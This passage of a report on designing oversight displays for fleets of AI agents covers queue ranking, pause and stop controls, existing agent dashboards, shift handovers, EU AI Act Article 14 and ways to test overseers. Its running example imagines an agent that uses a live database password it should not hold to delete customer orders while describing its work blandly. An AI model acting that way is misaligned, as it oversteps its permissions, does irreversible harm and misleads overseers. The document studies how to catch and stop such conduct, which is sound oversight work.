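| Ranked queue | What needs me first? | Alarms, approval requests and outside reports in one list | First few items always |
| Single-agent view | What happened, on what evidence? | Task, permissions, recent important actions and the state of the systems they touched | One click from the queue |
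| Controls | Can I stop the harm, and did it stop? | Pause, narrow permissions, stop, and the result of each command | Beside every queue item and agent |

The overview is a strip along the top of the ordinary screen. A second screen could divide the overseer's attention, as it may have done in the Idaho experiment.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give some support for keeping the strip permanently visible. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, they recommend icons and pop-ups for simple, predictable situations, and graphs that are always visible for complex, uncertain ones. They also recommend showing each number beside its past and expected values. For example, "12 agents hold the live password" is more informative beside "yesterday: 0". Their 14 rules are informed advice, based on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from designers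 rather than on a test with operators.

The queue needs a ranking rule that doesn't depend on how urgently an agent asks. A standard result in queueing theory is that the total cost of waiting is lowest if people first handle the item with the highest value of:

priority = cost of a minute's delay ÷ minutes needed to handle it

With invented figures for the online shop, counting each lost order as $1:

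| Item | Cost of a minute's delay | Minutes needed | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live orders disappearing | $300 | 5 | 60 |
| Spending far over budget | $50 | 2 | 25 |
| Agent asks to run a test | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent asks which of two designs to use | $1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The rule assumes that the harm from waiting rises steadily. It fails when the harm jumps at a deadline, such as when the deletions reach unpaid orders. The software should therefore move an item to the top when the time left before the deadline is close to the time needed to deal with it.

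The single-agent view puts the agent's claims next to evidence from the systems it used. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a layered view for a group of agents that share a task, with help for resolving conflicts between them. An overseer needs something like this when a problem arises between two agents, because neither agent's page would show it.

Pausing an agent keeps its work intact while the overseer investigates. Narrowing its permissions removes the dangerous access and lets the rest of the work continue. Stopping the agent ends the work, possibly halfway through. Each control should first show "sent" and change to "confirmed" only when the affected system reports the expected result.

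### One event, minute by minute

Suppose this display had been running when the shop's agent, here called agent 47, found the live database password. The agent deletes 300 orders a minute and will reach the unpaid ones after 20 minutes.

| Time | What the display shows | What the overseer does | Orders lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13:41 | Overview: "credentials" turns yellow as a twelfth agent reads the password. The new queue item ranks last. | Leaves it for later | 0 |
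| 14:01 | Overview: "customer records" turns red, and an alarm sounds. | Is busy with another agent's trace | 300 |
| 14:03 | Queue: the deletions rank first, with agent 47's name and 17 minutes left. The item offers to block all live deletions or pause the agent. | Pauses agent 47, in case an approved clean-up is running | 900 |
| 14:04 | Controls: "Agent paused. Deletions continue." | Blocks all live deletions | 1,200 |
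| 14:05 | Controls: "Confirmed. No deletions since 14:04:30." | Opens agent 47's page | 1,350 |
| 14:06 | Single-agent view: the agent read the password at 13:41, connected at 13:56 and started a script at 14:00. Eleven other agents have the same password. | Changes the password and stops the script | 1,350 |
| 14:09 | Overview: no agent can use the live database. "Customer records" is still red because orders are missing. | Starts restoring the backup | 1,350 |
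| 14:40 | Overview: restored orders match the backup. | Lifts the block | 0 |

The overseer's first remedy failed because the script kept running without the agent, and the display revealed this within a minute.

The display could also have prevented the whole event. At 13:41 the software put the cost of delay at zero because nobody had yet misused the password. It should have used an expected cost. If the chance of misuse were 1 in 1,000 per minute and the likely loss $6,000, each minute of delay would cost $6. Changing the password takes three minutes, so its priority would be 6 divided by 3, or 2, which is higher than that of either agent's question. A diligent overseer would probably have got to it within 19 minutes.

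### Screens that already exist

Many people who run several agents have no overview of them. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who runs seven agents in seven terminal windows. Separate windows don't show how a decision in one affects the work in another.

Makers of coding tools have started to replace these windows with lists. Anthropic's *Agent view* documents a screen in Claude Code that groups agents by whether they need input, are working or have finished. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a similar list for its agent, Copilot. Google's coding tool Antigravity has a manager window, and the company's *Browser Subagent View* explains how to inspect an agent that is using a web browser.

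In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a screen with one row per project, which about 30 members of their lab use. They designed it for people who leave agents running and review the work later. They call this asynchronous oversight, citing a 2026 dashboard by Kitano, Carlson and colleagues for research agents that coordinate with each other. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) draw the agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office.

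| Screen | Visible without a click | Hidden at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, agent view | Counts by state, and each agent's name, one-line summary and age | The full question and how long it has waited (one key); permission prompts and the full conversation (open the session) |
| GitHub, session list | The sessions | Log, progress, length and use of tokens |
| Google, Antigravity manager | The conversation with the agent | The browser agent's clicks, screenshots and requests to confirm an action |
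| Ye and colleagues | Progress bars, blocked projects, pending decisions and remaining quota | Blocker, next step and date of evidence (hover); checklist, files and earlier attempts (click) |
| Zhao and colleagues | All agents, with some detail for each | Task, files and debugging log (tabs); helper agents' traces (expand) |

All five are versions of the queue and the single-agent view. None has a permanent strip for critical functions, and most of them mainly signal that an agent has asked for something. That works when an agent has a question, but not when it is confidently doing harm. In Anthropic's agent view, agent 47 would have appeared under "Working", with the agent's own description of what it was doing beside its name, perhaps "removing old test orders". Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* indicates that its icon would have turned green when it finished.

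This design is reasonable for a developer with a few coding tasks, and the same company may run separate monitors for dangerous actions. The list becomes a problem when it is the only display for agents with access to live systems.

Smaller design choices can also hide information an overseer needs. Agent view puts finished, failed and stopped agents in one group called "Completed" and replaces the rows that don't fit with a line such as "6 more". A failed agent can be among those hidden rows, although the tool does send a notification when it fails. Agents started by other agents get no row of their own. Each row shows the time since its agent started, so an overseer has to open a panel to see which question has gone unanswered longest.

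Removing a queue can also cause problems. In *Restore the "Inbox" tab & Add Markdown Preview in Agent Manager*, an Antigravity user complains that tracking parallel agents became messy after Google dropped a tab that collected their pending tasks. Another, in *Cross-Project "Action Required" Inbox / Quick Access List*, describes digging through project folders to find agents that are waiting for approval. Both users want a shared queue, though two posts are too few to show how common the problem is.

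GitHub's *Introducing the Agents tab in your repository* (2026) describes logs that group similar tool calls to reduce noise. This makes a log much easier to skim, but a group labelled "1,000 deletions" could hide one on the live database. Grouping by affected system as well as type of action would avoid this.

Ye and colleagues' screen handles evidence best. An agent reports progress in a receipt that names an item on the project's checklist and the files that support the report. The software rejects the receipt if the item isn't on the checklist, or if a file is outside the project or doesn't match its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. In their example, 30 test runs make up 30% of a project, so when an agent raises its count from 17 to 23, the progress bar moves from 58.4% to 64.4%. Dark parts of the bar show progress backed by receipts, and a lighter part shows an earlier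 estimate with its date.

The hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the agent reported it, but not that the agent counted correctly or that the runs were any good. The screen measures progress and doesn't cover passwords, spending or contact between agents. Ye and colleagues have not yet compared the screen with an ordinary project table.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a dashboard for much larger numbers of agents, with charts of how many are in each stage and how often people intervene. It claims that the dashboard lets an organisation manage thousands of agents in a controlled way. These charts can help a manager plan staffing, but an overseer would also need to know which agent to stop.

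The controls differ most in how quickly they take effect. A message to a running Copilot agent takes effect after the current tool call finishes. If one call had run the shop's deletion script to the end, a correction would have arrived after the script had deleted everything. GitHub's separate stop button ends the run but keeps any code the agent has already submitted. In agent view, an ordinary reply to a working agent also waits in a queue, but "/stop" takes effect immediately. Zhao and colleagues' tool lets a message interrupt the agent's current turn. Overseers need to know these differences before an emergency, so each control should have a label showing when it will take effect.

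### What navigation costs

Every click to find something takes attention away from the problem. In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues use "interface management" to mean work on the screen itself, such as finding pages and arranging windows. They drew on published research, interviews with experts, visits to seven industrial sites and two simulator studies.

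O'Hara and colleagues found that operators did worse at their main task while they were managing the interface. They also found that operators under heavy workload managed the interface less, and so failed to look up information that might have been important. The second effect is more dangerous for a layered display, because the overseer is least likely to open the lower layers in the emergency they were built for.

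Searching for pages lengthens the queue, as switching between agents does. For the overseer of 28 agents, an extra 20 seconds of searching per request would raise the average wait from 7 minutes to nearly 12.

A better single-agent view can save some of that time. Zhao and colleagues had eight people answer questions about finished traces, such as how long the agent had spent on each part of the work. People took 90 seconds per question with a new interface and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, though one person's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

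The participants had five minutes to explore each interface, and the questions came with hints about where to look, so the study is weak evidence of how well people find things under pressure. An overseer who spent 90 seconds on each such question could answer only 13 in 20 minutes. The display should show the answers to the first few automatically. When the overseer selects an alarm, the affected system's readings, the agents involved and the prepared response should open together in a fixed part of the screen, and the overview should stay in place.

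### Handing over to the next shift

Agents run through the night, so one overseer will often have to take over a problem that another has only partly solved. In the shop, an overseer who arrives at 14:15 needs to know that a block on deletions is in force, why it is there and what has to happen before anyone lifts it. Otherwise they may see clean-up jobs failing and remove the block.

The display can assemble most of a handover from its own records:

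- functions that aren't normal
- blocks, exceptions and silenced alarms, with the time each one ends
- agents that are waiting, and what they are waiting for
- remedies that nobody has confirmed yet

The outgoing overseer then adds anything the records don't include, such as causes they have ruled out and things that look odd but haven't crossed a limit. It helps if the newcomer repeats the main points back, and if the outgoing overseer keeps answering the queue while the newcomer reads, so no backlog builds up.

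Current coding tools suit a single owner better than a team that works in shifts. Agent view lists the sessions one person started on their own machine. GitHub lets colleagues with access to the project read a person's cloud sessions but not steer the agent. When the shift changes, the team needs a way to transfer control of each session as well as its record.

Some warnings have to be passed on through many handovers. News of the discovery of the message board at OpenAI, for example, didn't reach the responsible leaders in time. A known abnormal condition should stay on the overview until a named person closes it and gives a reason.

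### Routing work by the overseer's load

A display could also change what it shows according to how busy the overseer is. In Conklin and colleagues' design for submarine crews, software chooses whether to handle each alert itself, show the operator the single riskiest step, ask for a full review, or send the alert to experts on shore. As the operator gets busier, an alert has to be more important to reach them.

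The design treats the operator's workload and the danger of an attack as separate factors. During a routine communications session, the submarine's crew has little to do but its network is open to outsiders, so the software should show more alerts. When the crew is evading a torpedo with all communications off, they are busy and the network is closed to outsiders, so it should show fewer. For the shop, a busy hour of trivial questions might justify holding back minor items, but not while many agents have access to payments.

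Conklin and colleagues consider body sensors too invasive and fragile for a submarine. They argue that their own estimate raises less of a privacy concern because it is based on the boat's situation and doesn't require anyone's consent.

That argument is weaker in an office, because the time someone spends reading each request describes the person, not a machine like the submarine whose depth is displayed. Overseers who fear being ranked by their reading time may hurry or click at random to look attentive. Conklin and colleagues recognise a related risk, that the estimate could disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs from their coworkers'.

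A company can avoid much of this by measuring the queue instead of the person. The number of open items and the age of the oldest one already show when someone has fallen behind. If the software also uses reading times, the company should delete them after the shift and keep them out of performance reviews. Overseers could also have a button to ask for help, which requires no measurement, though people under stress may not realise they need help.

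### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these features a legal matter. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do five things:

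| What the overseer must be able to do | Where the layered display supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Overview |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Monitors' miss rates and results of drills |
| Interpret its output correctly | Single-agent view |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approval requests and undo |
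| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Controls |

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people generally have to verify the match before anyone acts on it.

Most of the shop's agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category, which generally includes agents that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

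These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The last of the five abilities is the hardest to provide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, especially when they act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. It also notes that close oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an autonomous agent. A stop button that can't bring the agents to a safe state would be a poor way to meet Article 14. The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must notice problems, so a company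 has to choose one and test for it.

### Five ways to evaluate a display

The Idaho laboratory tried five ways to evaluate reactor displays in the early 1980s. Blackman and Gilmore rated each method from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Face validity is how closely a test resembles the real job.

| Method | What people did | Reliability | Face validity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception test | Spotted abnormal readings after seeing a display for 1 or 10 milliseconds | 5 | 1 | 3 |
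| Rating scale | Rated the display's density, format and other qualities | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Checklist | Checked 93 points of good design | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulation without control | Detected and identified 18 simulated faults | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulation with control | Operated the plant through simulated faults | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scores are the laboratory's own judgements of methods it had developed. Blackman and Gilmore point out that checklists and rating scales measure features of the display, not what people do with it. A screen can meet every point on a checklist and still lead operators to the wrong diagnosis, so the checklist may be less useful for the effort than it seems.

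The methods that take little effort are therefore best for early drafts. Jalaeian and colleagues' rules could serve as a checklist, with evaluators scoring each rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied). Once the draft passes, the team can replay recorded incidents and ask people what is wrong. Only a simulation that lets people control the agents can test whether they choose the right remedy and notice when it fails.

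Interactive simulation should be cheaper for agents than for reactors, because agents can run on a copy of the shop with invented customers. But a live agent may behave differently in each session. To compare two displays fairly, the team has to script the faulty agent so that every participant faces the same event.

### Freezing the simulation

A simulation can also test what people understand before they act. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens, asks several questions and compares the answers with the true state. The questions cover her three levels of situation awareness. In the shop they might be:

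1. Which agents can reach the live database?
2. Why are orders disappearing?
3. When will the deletions reach an unpaid order?

If people answered the first question well and the second poorly, that would mean the overview works but the single-agent view doesn't. A score for the whole task wouldn't show which view had failed.

The method's weakness is that it tests memory. An overseer of 100 agents can't remember which of them have a password and shouldn't have to, because the screen shows it. Someone who knows exactly where to look could therefore score poorly. To address this, the experimenter can ask some questions with the display still on and measure how quickly and accurately people answer. This interrupts them less, but a question may direct them to something they had overlooked.

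### Testing the whole team

Testing a display with one person at a time misses problems that arise between people. Two overseers may each assume that the other is handling an alarm, or undo each other's work. Nuclear regulators therefore expect full crews to test a finished control room in realistic simulated emergencies, as NuScale's crews did.

An equivalent test of an agent display would use the real team, the final software and a normal amount of routine work. It should last long enough to include a change of shift. At least one scenario should involve a shared fault that hits many agents together, and another should have the display freeze. The designers shouldn't know the scenarios in advance, so that they can't tune the display to them.

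The team also needs to set a pass mark before the test starts, such as stopping every series of deletions before it reaches an unpaid order. Otherwise the team can easily watch a crew struggle and decide afterwards that the crew did well enough.

### Planted events in real work

People in a simulation know that something will go wrong, and they may be much less alert during ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on overseeing AI consists mostly of theory and controlled studies with artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study what people do in real settings.

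Planting harmless test events in live work helps to check whether overseers notice problems. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. In a shop run by AI agents, a scripted agent could start deleting fake customer records that look real to the overseer. The software should reveal the test as soon as the overseer responds, and cancel it if a real alarm occurs. Someone outside the shift must know about the test so that nobody shuts down the shop because of it.

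The number of events depends on how precise the answer has to be. If overseers detect about 90% of them, then for 95% confidence:

events needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ margin²

| Margin | Range around 90% | Events needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 80% to 100% | 35 |
| 5 points | 85% to 95% | 139 |
| 3 points | 87% to 93% | 385 |
| 2 points | 88% to 92% | 865 |

With five overseers and one planted event per person per day, 139 events would take 28 working days. The company would need about 200 events with each of two displays to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one.

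A company that doesn't need the exact detection rate, only evidence that it is above 90%, can test with fewer events. Detecting all of 29 events, or all but one of 46, shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. But overseers who really detect 95% of events would pass the 29-event test less than a quarter of the time.

These figures assume that the events are independent, which isn't quite true when one person faces several. If each overseer gets ten events and one person's results have a correlation of 0.1, 139 events give only about as much information as 73 independent ones. To estimate the performance of overseers in general to within five points, the company would need about 265 events, spread over 27 people. A company interested only in its present five overseers can ignore this correction.

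Planted events probably make overseers look better than they are, because one a day is far more frequent than real disasters, and people who find something regularly keep looking. Spacing the events further apart would be more realistic, but at one per person per month, five overseers would need more than two years to reach 139 events. By then the agents would be running on different models and probably doing different work.
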